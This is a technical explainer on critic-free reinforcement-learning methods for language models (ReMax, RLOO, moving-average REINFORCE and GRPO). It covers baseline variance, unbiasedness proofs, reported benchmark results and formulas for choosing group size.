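The greedy reward differs from the mean reward by 0.5, which adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the minimum of 0.375. The reward of another sampled response equals the mean on average but varies around it, which adds 0.375. In general, under these assumptions, the greedy reward is the better baseline of the two if it lies within one standard deviation of the mean.

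Captioning experiments fit this pattern. In *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, Luo (2020) used one sampled caption as the baseline instead of the greedy one, and the CIDEr score fell from 122.7 to 122.1. With the average score of four other sampled captions as the baseline, it rose to 123.9. Luo also measured lower gradient variance with this average than with the greedy baseline throughout training. Rennie and colleagues had earlier found that, in the first pass through the data, when most sampled captions scored far below the greedy one, the gradient variance was much higher than with a learned baseline, though it was generally lower later.

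A greedy baseline can be worse than none. *VGAS* (2026), a paper on steering diffusion models with rewards, shows that a constant baseline reduces variance only if it lies between zero and twice the best baseline. In the example the best baseline is 1.0, so a greedy reward of 1.5 reduces variance and one above 2.0 would increase it. If the reward model scored every response 1 point lower, the expected reward would be zero, and subtracting the greedy reward of 0.5 would raise the average squared advantage from 0.375 to 0.625. ReMax would behave exactly as before, but the best baseline would now be zero, which plain REINFORCE happens to use already.

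### What the theory covers

Li and colleagues prove that the ReMax estimator is unbiased if responses come from the policy's own distribution. Their experiments departed slightly from this condition by sampling only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. They also mention that ReMax can average the log-probabilities over tokens for stability. If an implementation does this by dividing by the length of each response, the baseline no longer cancels, as in the example of the 100-token and 200-token responses.

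The ReMax paper also gives an upper bound on the variance, which grows with the square of the largest reward and the square of the response length, and shrinks as the batch grows. This bound doesn't show that the baseline reduces variance, because the same argument gives a bound four times lower for REINFORCE without a baseline. Subtracting one reward from another can double the largest possible magnitude, which the bound squares.

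The convergence theorem states that ReMax approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero but the policy may be far from the best one. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√k at step k, and that the policy has separate parameters for every possible partial response, like a lookup table, whereas a real language model shares its parameters across all texts. The proof also holds for any other valid baseline within the range of the rewards, including zero, so it gives no reason to prefer the greedy one.

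Only one result compares the variance of ReMax with that of plain REINFORCE, and it covers a choice between two responses with positive rewards r₁ > r₂. ReMax has the lower variance if the probability of the better response is below

1/2 + r₂ / ( 2(r₁ − r₂) )

(The paper's main text misprints the numerator as r₁, which would make the condition true for every policy. The proof in the appendix has r₂.) For rewards of 11 and 10, the limit is 5.5, so ReMax always helps. For rewards of 2 and 0.5, the limit is about 0.67, compared with about 0.78 when the baseline is the expected reward. Both limits fall below 1 only when the better reward is more than twice the worse one, and the greedy baseline's limit is then always lower.

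The limit exists because the greedy response changes during training. Once the better response is the more probable one, its reward becomes the baseline and its advantage is zero. The policy then learns only from samples of the worse response, which become increasingly rare and have large gradients. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be useful in practice, since slower learning at that stage could keep the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward model. But noisy gradients are a poor way to slow training, because they also make individual updates less reliable. A lower learning rate or an earlier stop would be more predictable.

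### Results on Llama 2 and Mistral

Li and colleagues first tested ReMax on Llama-2-7B with full-hh-rlhf, a set of 112,000 training dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used 20% of the data for supervised fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning. GPT-4 then judged each trained model's answers to 805 new prompts against the supervised model's answers. ReMax won 81.4% of the comparisons and PPO 78.3%. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, won 68.3%. Training the DPO model further with ReMax gave the best result, 84.7%.

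ReMax's lead over DPO is large, but its lead over PPO is uncertain. The gap with PPO is 3.1 percentage points, and with 805 prompts the standard error of the difference between two such win rates is about 2 points. In a direct comparison reported in Li and colleagues' code repository, GPT-4 preferred ReMax to PPO 63.6% of the time, which is stronger evidence of a difference on these prompts. Part of that difference may be due to length, if the judge favours long answers. In all three sample questions that the paper prints with answers from the Llama models, the ReMax answer is the longest, and the one about soil for cacti repeats its advice on drainage and organic matter several times.

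The second experiment started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which had already gone through instruction tuning, and used UltraRM-13B, an openly available reward model. GPT-4 judged the results on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval measures how often a model's answers beat those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and MT-Bench rates conversations on a scale up to 10. Before ReMax training, the model scored 92.78% and 7.516. The table gives both scores after training on different numbers of prompts from three sources:

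| Source of prompts | 10,000 prompts | 20,000 prompts | 40,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 94.29%, 7.578 | 93.41%, 7.569 | 93.11%, 7.538 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 94.40%, 7.584 | 93.91%, 7.659 | 92.86%, 7.638 |
| ShareGPT | 94.28%, 7.606 | 94.78%, 7.739 | 92.80%, 7.534 |

The best model scored 94.78% on AlpacaEval and 7.739 on MT-Bench, a record at the time for open models with 7 billion parameters. The gain of 2 percentage points on AlpacaEval was small, equal to about 16 of the benchmark's 805 questions. Li and colleagues also picked this model as the best of nine runs, each with a single random seed, using the same benchmarks on which they reported its results. They did not compare it with PPO because they lacked the computing resources to tune a PPO run.

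Increasing the number of prompts from 20,000 to 40,000 lowered both scores for all three sources, and with ShareGPT it erased nearly the whole gain. Li and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation, in which the policy keeps raising the reward model's score after the answers have stopped improving, and they conclude that training needs stronger regularisation. Dropping the critic does not prevent this, because the policy is still trained on the same imperfect reward.

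### Later comparisons and use

Since 2025, researchers have mostly used ReMax as a point of comparison for newer methods. In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two reasoning models on mathematics problems with pass-or-fail rewards and averaged their accuracy over five benchmarks. They compared several methods, including ReMax, PPO, RLOO and GRPO. RLOO and GRPO sample a group of responses to each prompt and compute the baseline by averaging rewards within the group. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, ReMax reached 46.7%, compared with 44.1% for PPO, 46.2% for RLOO and 47.1% for GRPO with eight responses per prompt. The results were closer on the 7-billion-parameter model, where ReMax reached 57.1%, PPO 56.4%, RLOO 57.0% and GRPO 57.4%. ReMax came within half a percentage point of GRPO on both models, even though its baseline, the greedy response's reward, is always 0 or 1 in these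 tasks and cannot match a success rate in between.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *REINFORCE++* that ReMax scored between the two group methods on a test of chat ability, with 44.6 for RLOO, 45.1 for ReMax and 46.8 for GRPO. These differences are too small to rank the methods with confidence, but neither study suggests that the greedy baseline performs badly.

The change log of the original ReMax code ends in December 2023, but as of July 2026, verl, a widely used open-source library for reinforcement learning with language models, still included ReMax among its built-in advantage estimators. Another library, rLLM, lists estimators for its Tinker backend that include REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO, but not ReMax. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends starting with GRPO.

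Group methods are probably preferred partly because ReMax generates two responses and trains on only one. If the second response were sampled instead of greedy, its reward would be a noisier baseline in the four-response example, but the policy could also learn from that response, using the first response's reward as the baseline.

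## RLOO: the average of the other responses as baseline

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples a group of responses to each prompt and trains the policy on all of them. The baseline for each response is the average reward of the others in its group. With G responses to prompt x, the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = R(x,yᵢ) − [ sum of R(x,yⱼ) over all j ≠ i ] / (G−1)

R is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty for the whole response. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, and the gradient estimate is the average of Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ|x) over the group. In the four-response example, leaving out the penalty, the advantages are:

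| Response | Reward | Average of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.17 | −0.67 |
| D | 0.5 | 1.17 | −0.67 |

Each baseline adds no bias because the policy samples the responses independently. Each reward appears in all four terms of the estimate, so the terms are correlated, but correlation does not bias their average.

The estimator is older than its use in RLHF. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, used it to train a network on the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities. The baseline is "free" because averaging the gradient over four samples already requires generating and scoring them, and computing the baselines takes only a few additions. In their slides for *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by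 Sampling Without Replacement* (2020), the same researchers credit the baseline to 2016 work by Mnih and Rezende.

### RLOO as a comparison of pairs

The same estimate can be written as an average over all pairs of responses in the group. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that each pair contributes

½ · (rᵢ − rⱼ) · ( ∇ log π(yᵢ|x) − ∇ log π(yⱼ|x) )

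For each pair of responses, the update makes the higher-scoring one more likely and the lower-scoring one less likely, in proportion to the difference between their rewards. Response A scores 1.0 higher than B and 1.5 higher than each of C and D, so its advantage is the average of these three differences, 1.33. B scores 1.0 lower than A and 0.5 higher than each of C and D, so its advantage is zero.

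Because only the gaps count, adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves RLOO's update exactly as it was.

### Including a response's own reward

It may seem simpler to subtract one number, the average of the whole group, from every reward. For A this gives 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0 instead of 1.33. The two versions differ only by a constant factor:

Aᵢ = G/(G−1) · ( rᵢ − average reward of the whole group )

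This is because the reward minus the full average equals the average of rᵢ − rⱼ over all G responses, including response i itself, for which the difference is always zero. Dividing by G instead of G−1 therefore understates the average difference from the other responses. With four responses, the correction factor is 4/3, which turns advantages of 1.0, 0, −0.5 and −0.5 into RLOO's 1.33, 0, −0.67 and −0.67.

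Using the average of all G responses as the baseline multiplies each RLOO advantage by (G−1)/G. Since RLOO is unbiased, the expected gradient shrinks by the same factor, to half its true size with two responses and about 98% with 64. A higher learning rate can offset this. Adam, the optimiser that most language-model training uses, largely does so automatically because it rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients.

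The factor matters more if group size differs between prompts in one batch. A prompt with two responses would keep half of its gradient and a prompt with sixteen would keep 94%, so the smaller group would get too little weight. Leaving each response's own reward out of the baseline avoids this.

### RLOO and ReMax with the same number of responses

We can also use the assumptions from the earlier four-response example to see what ReMax loses by training on only one of its two responses. ReMax's average squared advantage, which determines the variance of the gradient estimate, was 0.625.

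RLOO with two sampled responses has a noisier baseline, with an average squared advantage of 0.75. But it averages over the two responses, which reduces the variance of the final estimate to 0.375 in the same units. One response with a perfect baseline would give the same variance, so ReMax would only match RLOO even if the greedy reward exactly equaled the mean reward.

With four responses, RLOO's variance falls to 0.125. Averaging two rounds of ReMax, which also takes four responses, would give a variance of about 0.31. These figures ignore the small contribution from the true gradient, and the comparison could change if rare responses had both unusual rewards and large gradients.

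### The moving-average baseline

A cheaper baseline needs only one response per prompt. Ahmadian and colleagues subtract the average of all rewards from training so far:

b = (1/S) · (sum of the rewards from S training steps)

The running average takes almost no compute or memory to maintain, but it is the same for every prompt. If rewards have averaged 3.0 over the run, all four responses in the example score below the baseline, and training on any of them makes that response less likely.

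An average over the whole run also lags behind an improving policy. If rewards rise steadily from 0 to 4, the average near the end is about 2, so most responses have a positive advantage even when they are mediocre for the current policy. Giving recent rewards more weight would reduce the lag, but the baseline would still not account for differences between prompts.

### Tests on summaries and dialogues

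Ahmadian and colleagues at the AI company Cohere compared both baselines with PPO on two datasets. TL;DR contains Reddit posts to summarise and about 93,000 pairs of summaries that people compared. Anthropic-HH contains the dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness that Li and colleagues also used for ReMax. The policies started from Pythia-6.9B, an openly available model, on both datasets and from Llama-7B on the dialogues only.

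In another test, Ahmadian and colleagues set λ = 1 and removed both clipping and the probability ratio. The resulting algorithm, which they call vanilla policy gradient, still trains a critic but uses it only as a baseline for each token.

For the main comparison, GPT-4 judged answers to held-out prompts, about 1,000 per dataset. On TL;DR it compared each summary with the human-written one, and on the dialogues it compared each answer with the one that people had preferred in the dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won:

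| Method | Responses per prompt | TL;DR, Pythia | Dialogues, Pythia | Dialogues, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO | 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT | 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RAFT | 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE, moving average | 1 | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 1 | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | none | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

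RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) samples several responses and trains the policy to imitate the one with the highest reward. DPO does not sample responses during training.

RLOO with four responses beat PPO's win rate by 10.3 and 14.5 percentage points on the two Pythia tasks and by 32.1 points on Llama. Removing the critic accounts for little of these gaps. On Llama, switching from PPO to vanilla policy gradient, which still has a critic, raised the win rate by 20.3 points. Replacing the critic with a moving average added 3.0 points. The remaining 8.8 came with the move to RLOO, which has a better baseline but also generates four times as many responses per prompt. On the Pythia tasks, replacing the critic added only 0.3 and 1.5 points.

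With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of a difference between two win rates is about 2 points, so vanilla policy gradient and REINFORCE with a moving average performed roughly equally well. This is still useful evidence for critic-free training, because a baseline that needs almost no computation did as well as a trained critic with several billion parameters. It could also mean that this critic was poor, since one that predicted rewards well for each prompt should have done better than a single number used for all prompts.

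Increasing RLOO's responses per prompt from two to four raised the win rate on TL;DR but lowered it on the dialogues with Pythia. The average win rate over the three tasks rose only from 61.3% to 61.9%. Each win rate also seems to come from one trained policy, so the standard error doesn't include the uncertainty from differences between training runs.

PPO's result with Llama on the dialogues looks like a failed run. Its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses, 47.2 for REINFORCE and 39.1 for vanilla policy gradient. PPO's answers were therefore about one short sentence long, which can rarely be better than a full reply to a request for help. The policy may have converged on short answers because they reliably earned an acceptable reward, or because of errors in the critic. Either way, different settings might have prevented it, so the 32-point gap is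 weak evidence of how a well-tuned PPO run would compare with RLOO.

Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check GPT-4's verdicts against human preferences. They also did not study over-optimisation. Both omissions apply to every method in the table, so they affect the absolute win rates more than the ranking, unless GPT-4's verdicts are biased towards a style that some methods produce more than others. Length is an obvious candidate, since it ranges from 16.5 tokens for PPO to 104.4 for DPO.

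### The reward-noise test

Ahmadian and colleagues also tested how well RLOO tolerates random error in the reward. They added normally distributed noise with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 5 to the reward model's output, and measured the reward without the noise. This reward fell for both RLOO and RAFT, but it fell far more for RAFT at the two higher noise levels.

RAFT trains only on the top-ranked response, so if reward noise changes which response ranks first, RAFT imitates the wrong one with full weight. In RLOO, the noise adds to the advantage. If the noise averages zero and does not depend on the response, it makes the updates vary more but does not change their average.

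A related test varied the KL penalty. With a weak penalty (β = 0.1), RLOO and RAFT moved equally far from the reference model, but RLOO earned more reward. With β between 0.25 and 1, RAFT earned less reward than RLOO and also moved further from the reference model. A strong penalty can change which response ranks highest, and RAFT is again sensitive to that.

The noise test did not include PPO, so it cannot show whether removing the critic makes training more or less robust to noise. It also covered only errors that are independent of the response. If a reward model consistently overrates long answers, the error does not average out, and a model trained with RLOO will learn to write long answers.

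### Later comparisons with PPO

PPO can do well on the same summarisation task with models of the same family. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's TL;DR experiments from scratch and documented more than 20 details of the code that affect the result. Their PPO-trained Pythia models improved with size, and those with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model.

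Hugging Face then used RLOO to train policies, starting from that project's supervised models and using its reward models. *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) reports that the 6.9-billion-parameter policy, trained with two responses per prompt, won 78.7% of comparisons with the reference summaries when GPT-4 was the judge. The original RLOO experiments reached 74.2%. But the post describes RLOO as competitive with PPO, not clearly better, so the 10-point lead on TL;DR seems to depend on how well PPO is implemented and tuned.

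Hugging Face also ran into a numerical problem. Its code put RLOO into PPO's clipped objective and treated the whole response as one action, so the probability ratio for a response was the product of the ratios for its tokens. All these ratios should equal 1 before the first update, but the generation and training code round differently, and in the compact bfloat16 number format the ratio for a token was typically off by about 5%. If such errors are independent, they add up to about 35% over 50 tokens, well beyond a clipping limit of 20%.

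As a result, clipping discarded the gradient for 20–40% of RLOO's batch, compared with about 3% for PPO, which clips each token separately. Taking more gradient steps per batch hardly changed RLOO's percentage, which suggests that the clipping came from rounding rather than real changes in the policy. The ratio isn't needed if training takes one step per batch, as in the original REINFORCE, so the flaw is more in the implementation than in the estimator. Hugging Face's training library, TRL, still supports RLOO, according to its *RLOO Trainer* documentation.

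In a larger comparison from Google, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with about 17 algorithms on the same two datasets, in more than 3,500 runs. They gave every algorithm the same compute budget and tried three values for each of three settings. They describe the hyperparameter search in the earlier Cohere study as somewhat limited.

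RLOO itself was not among the algorithms, but two methods without a critic were: plain REINFORCE and GRPO. The table shows how often the best policies beat the supervised model, according to a 7-billion-parameter judge:

| Method | TL;DR | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE without a baseline | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

The results support the earlier ranking, and PPO also ranked last of these four on both tasks with a 2-billion-parameter judge. However, each win rate is based on 200 prompts, so the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 5 points, and Spangher and colleagues put the judge's accuracy at only 70%. GRPO's lead on TL;DR is too large for the choice of prompts alone to explain, but plain REINFORCE's lead of 6 to 8 points is less certain. The paper describes the baseline in the second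 row only as typically the state's expected value, so it may be learned.

The search also favoured simple algorithms. For PPO, it varied the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty and the sampling temperature, but not the clipping range, the critic's learning rate or λ, the setting that mattered most in the Cohere experiments. Three values for each tuned setting may be enough for REINFORCE, which has few other settings. The comparison is fair for someone who wants a method that works with little tuning, but it is weak evidence of PPO's best performance.

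RLOO also slightly outperformed PPO in Wang and colleagues' mathematics runs, described earlier. Across all these studies, methods without a critic match or beat PPO, and their advantage is smallest where PPO was carefully implemented.

### Choosing the group size

A training step with a budget of 512 responses can use 256 prompts with two responses each, eight prompts with 64 each, or anything in between. Using more responses per prompt improves the baseline, but the step then covers fewer prompts and represents the whole training set less well. Choices vary widely in practice. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025), for example, used RLOO with only two prompts per update and 32 responses to each.

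The pairwise form of RLOO makes it possible to calculate the best compromise. An average over all pairs in a sample is what statisticians call a U-statistic, and a decomposition that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948 splits its error into separate parts. Zhou and colleagues applied this to the gradient, and Gong and colleagues refined the result into an exact formula. With B prompts and G responses to each, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true gradient is

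c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G−1))

The three constants depend on the policy and the training data:

- c₁ measures how much the true gradient differs from prompt to prompt. Only more prompts can reduce this error.
- c₂ measures how much responses to the same prompt would scatter the estimate if the baseline were exactly the expected reward. This error shrinks with the total number of responses, however they are divided.
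- c₃ measures the extra scatter from estimating the baseline. It combines the size of the gradients with the variance of the rewards, because each response's gradient is multiplied by the chance errors in the rewards of the others.

For a fixed total of N = BG responses, multiplying the formula by N gives c₁G + c₂ + c₃/(G−1). The first term grows with the group size and the last one shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best group size:

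G = 1 + √(c₃/c₁)

Gong and colleagues measured the constants on several tasks. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems in mathematics, c₃ was about 291 times c₁ and 0.92 times c₂ after 150 training steps of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Taking c₁ as 1 therefore makes c₃ 291 and c₂ about 316. The table works out the error for 512 responses, in units of c₁/512:

| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Error from c₁ | Error from c₂ | Error from c₃ | Total |
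|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 2 | 316 | 291 | 609 |
| 4 | 128 | 4 | 316 | 97 | 417 |
| 8 | 64 | 8 | 316 | 42 | 366 |
| 16 | 32 | 16 | 316 | 19 | 351 |
| 32 | 16 | 32 | 316 | 9 | 357 |
| 64 | 8 | 64 | 316 | 5 | 385 |

The formula gives a best group size of 1 + √291, or about 18 responses per prompt. Any group size from 8 to 32 keeps the error within about 4% of the minimum. Groups that are too large raise the error less than groups that are too small. Here, 64 responses per prompt raise it by only 10%, while pairs raise it by 73%.

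The best size differs between tasks. Based on the measured ratios, it is about 4 for converting numbers between bases, 6 for decimal arithmetic, 7 for finding prime factors and 24 for DAPO-Math-17k, a collection of harder mathematics problems. The measurements cover only the last four of the model's 28 layers, because calculating gradients for the whole model would have taken too much compute, so the true values may differ somewhat.

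In all five tasks c₂ and c₃ were nearly equal, with ratios between 0.91 and 1.01. If they were exactly equal, the last two terms of the error formula would add up to c₂/(B(G−1)), which is the error that G−1 responses per prompt would leave with a perfect baseline. Estimating the baseline from the group therefore increases the error about as much as dropping one response per prompt. A critic that predicted the expected reward for each prompt perfectly would reduce the error only about as much as adding one response per prompt. To reduce it further, the critic would also have to judge individual tokens.

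An experiment by Zhou and colleagues fits this calculation. They used 500 arithmetic questions and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare the gradient error with no baseline, the leave-one-out average, and the true expected reward. The leave-one-out average always gave a smaller error than no baseline. With eight responses per prompt, its error was close to that of the true expected reward, and with 32 or 64 the two were nearly indistinguishable.

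### Tests of the formula in training

A more accurate gradient should lead to a better policy, but the effect is hard to detect. Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K five times at each of several group sizes from 4 to 128, with 1,024 responses per step. Groups of 32 gave the highest accuracy at every checkpoint but one, but most of the differences were not statistically significant, as one would expect from a flat curve.

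They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems, once for each setting. With 1,024 and 2,048 responses per step, groups of 64 did best, at 78.2% in both cases. With 4,096, groups of 128 did best, at 77.6%. The best result with 4,096 responses was slightly lower than with 1,024, so chance differences between runs are probably at least as big as the effect of group size.

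Zhou and colleagues call the best group size universal because their formula for it contains neither the budget nor the number of training steps. But the formula's constants depend on the policy, which changes as it learns. Gong and colleagues found that the best size can change during training and tends to be larger at the first step than at later ones, so it is universal across budgets at most.

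This led Gong and colleagues to adjust the group size during training. At the start, at steps 25 and 50, and every 50 steps after that, their method samples a separate pilot set of responses, estimates c₁ and c₃, and sets a new group size. Because c₁ is small and appears in the denominator, a pilot estimate near zero would make the calculated group size enormous. To prevent this, they add a safety margin to the estimated error of each group size, based on how uncertain the estimate is, so that the method picks a very large group only if the pilot data clearly support it.

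The adaptive method was compared with fixed group sizes in training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the DAPO problems. The average accuracies over ten mathematics benchmarks were:

| Group size | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4 | 40.8% |
| 8 | 43.7% |
| 16 | 44.2% |
| 32 | 41.4% |
| 64 | 44.5% |
| Adaptive | 45.1% |

The adaptive run had the highest average and the best score on six of the ten benchmarks, but its average was only 0.7 points above that of the best fixed group size. Groups of 32 scored about 3 points below groups of both 16 and 64. The theory predicts a smooth curve, so this dip is most likely noise, and noise that large could also explain the adaptive run's lead. The smaller experiments, averaged over five runs, are more convincing. On GSM8K and several synthetic tasks, the adaptive method generally had the highest accuracy throughout training.

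Adapting the group size added 7–10% to the training time, much less than training the model five or six times to find a good fixed size would add. This saving may be the method's main practical benefit. A fixed size of 16 would have come within a percentage point of the adaptive result on the DAPO problems.

All these measurements come from tasks with verifiable rewards, and nobody has shown that the same ratios hold for a learned reward model. However, the best GRPO runs of Spangher and colleagues on summaries and dialogues used groups of 10 or 20 rather than 50, which is in the same range. The formula also assigns the same number of responses to every prompt, although a group whose responses all earn the same reward contributes nothing to the update. It describes plain RLOO, which, unlike GRPO, does not divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

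## GRPO: rewards normalised within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Shao, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They wanted to save the memory and compute that a critic needs, and to avoid the difficulty of training one from a single score per response. Comparing responses within a group also suits reward models, which are trained on comparisons between responses.

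### The algorithm

For each prompt, a GRPO step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of G responses.
2. The reward model, or a program that checks answers, gives each response a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. Every token in a response receives the resulting number as its advantage.
5. The optimiser updates the policy with PPO's clipped objective and a KL penalty.

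In the four-response example, the mean reward is 1.0, so the differences are 1.0, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. Their squares average 0.375, which makes the standard deviation 0.61. Dividing by it gives advantages of 1.63 for A, 0 for B, and −0.82 each for C and D. (Some code divides the sum of squares by G−1 instead of G, which gives 1.41, 0, −0.71 and −0.71.)

RLOO's advantages for the same responses were 1.33, 0, −0.67 and −0.67. GRPO's are all 1.22 times as large, so their proportions are the same. This factor varies between prompts because it depends on the spread of the rewards.

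The full objective, which training maximises, is

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ [ min( ρᵢₜAᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε) · Aᵢ ) − β Kᵢₜ ]

where Lᵢ is the number of tokens in response i, ρᵢₜ is PPO's probability ratio for token t of that response, and Kᵢₜ is an estimate of the KL divergence at that token. GRPO thus departs from the plain policy gradient in three ways besides clipping: it divides by the standard deviation, it divides by the response length, and it places the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward.

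Shao and colleagues also tried a version of GRPO that scores every step of a solution. It standardises the step scores across the whole group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the standardised scores from its own step onwards. Tokens in the same response can then have different advantages without a critic, but the reward model must be able to score unfinished solutions. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this version did better than the one that gives each response a single score.

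### The DeepSeekMath experiments

In their main experiment, Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from worked solutions. They used about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH, with 64 responses per question and a KL coefficient of 0.04. The rewards came from a learned reward model, although GRPO later became best known for training with verifiable rewards.

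Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. The model was the first open one to pass 50% on MATH, in early 2024. Accuracy on CMATH, a set of Chinese school problems, rose from 84.6% to 88.8%, although the training questions were in English. The gains show that GRPO could improve a strong model, but not which part of the algorithm was responsible. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO also beat a method that trains the policy to imitate only its own correct responses.

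When the 7-billion-parameter model answered each question several times, its most common answer was correct more often after training, but the chance that at least one answer was correct did not improve. Shao and colleagues concluded that training had mostly made the model give correct answers more reliably, without adding much to its underlying abilities.

Like ReMax, the first large GRPO run took only one gradient step per batch, so clipping had no effect. The run was therefore close to REINFORCE with standardised rewards, a KL penalty and division by response length.

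### Advantages and objectives are separate choices

GRPO refers to both a way to compute advantages and an objective that uses them, but practitioners can use either one alone. Hugging Face combined RLOO's advantages with PPO's clipped objective, and standardised rewards would work equally well in a plain policy gradient.

Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *Or Else*, kept GRPO's advantage estimates but replaced the clipped objective with one that uses only the sign of the advantage. The new objective moves a token's log-probability in the direction of that sign and stops once the change passes a set margin. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, with two responses per prompt and three runs per method. The final reward averaged 0.46 with the new objective and 0.49 with the clipped one. The clipped runs had a standard deviation of 0.08,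 so the results don't show a clear difference between the methods.

Using only the sign lost nothing in this test. In a group of two, the standardised rewards are +1 and −1 unless the responses tie, so GRPO itself discards the size of the reward difference, which RLOO would keep.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. The effect is easiest to calculate for pass-or-fail rewards. Suppose the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p and earns 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is p, so the plain policy gradient is ∇p. The standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1−p)).

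In a very large group, the observed mean and standard deviation are almost equal to their true values. Subtracting the mean leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation turns it into

∇p / √(p(1−p))

By the chain rule, the gradient of any function h(p) is h′(p)∇p. GRPO therefore follows the gradient of the function whose derivative is 1/√(p(1−p)). That function is

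h(p) = 2 · arcsin(√p)

because the derivative of arcsin(u) is 1/√(1−u²), and setting u = √p gives 2 · 1/√(1−p) · 1/(2√p). Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derived this result. RLOO raises the average success rate over the training prompts, while GRPO with large groups raises the average of this arcsine function.

The difference matters when improving on one prompt makes the policy worse on another. Raising a success rate from 50% to 51% adds 0.02 to the arcsine objective, but raising it from 1% to 2%, or from 98% to 99%, adds 0.083, about four times as much. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves.

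Practical groups are much smaller than this calculation assumes. Davis and Recht also give an exact formula for finite groups, in which the factor that multiplies ∇p is

w(p) = Σₛ cₛ · P(s of the other G−1 responses are correct)

Here cₛ is the difference between the advantage a response would get if it were correct and the advantage it would get if it were wrong. With four responses, c₀ to c₃ are 1.73, 1.58, 1.58 and 1.73. These values are so similar that w(p) hardly depends on p. The table applies the formula to other group sizes and gives each prompt's weight relative to a prompt with a 50% success rate:

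| Group size | Success rate of 10% or 90% | Success rate of 1% or 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 1.41 |
| 64 | 1.64 | 3.40 |
| Very large | 1.67 | 5.03 |

With two or three responses, every mixed group has the same standard deviation, so the division only rescales the whole gradient. With eight, it reweights prompts mildly. If the model answers a prompt correctly 1% of the time, most of that prompt's groups contain no correct response and add nothing to the update, which largely offsets the larger advantages in the rare mixed groups. The arcsine result describes the 64-response groups in DeepSeekMath well, except at extreme success rates, but it describes small groups poorly. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and a larger constant brings the objective closer to the plain success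 rate.

It is unclear whether the reweighting does harm. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call it a difficulty bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. It is a bias if the goal is the average success rate, but GRPO still follows the gradient of a sensible objective. Davis and Recht point out that a policy that answers every prompt correctly is optimal under either objective, so the choice affects only how training proceeds and the trade-offs between prompts when the policy cannot answer them all correctly. They see no reason to prefer the arcsine, or any similar transformation, to the success rate itself.

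With a learned reward model, dividing by the group's standard deviation also puts prompts on a common scale. If scores for short stories spread ten times as widely as scores for factual questions, RLOO's advantages for the stories are ten times as large, while GRPO's are about equal. This is useful when a run combines rewards from different sources. But a wide spread can also mean that some responses are much better than others, and GRPO discards that information.

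### Nearly equal rewards

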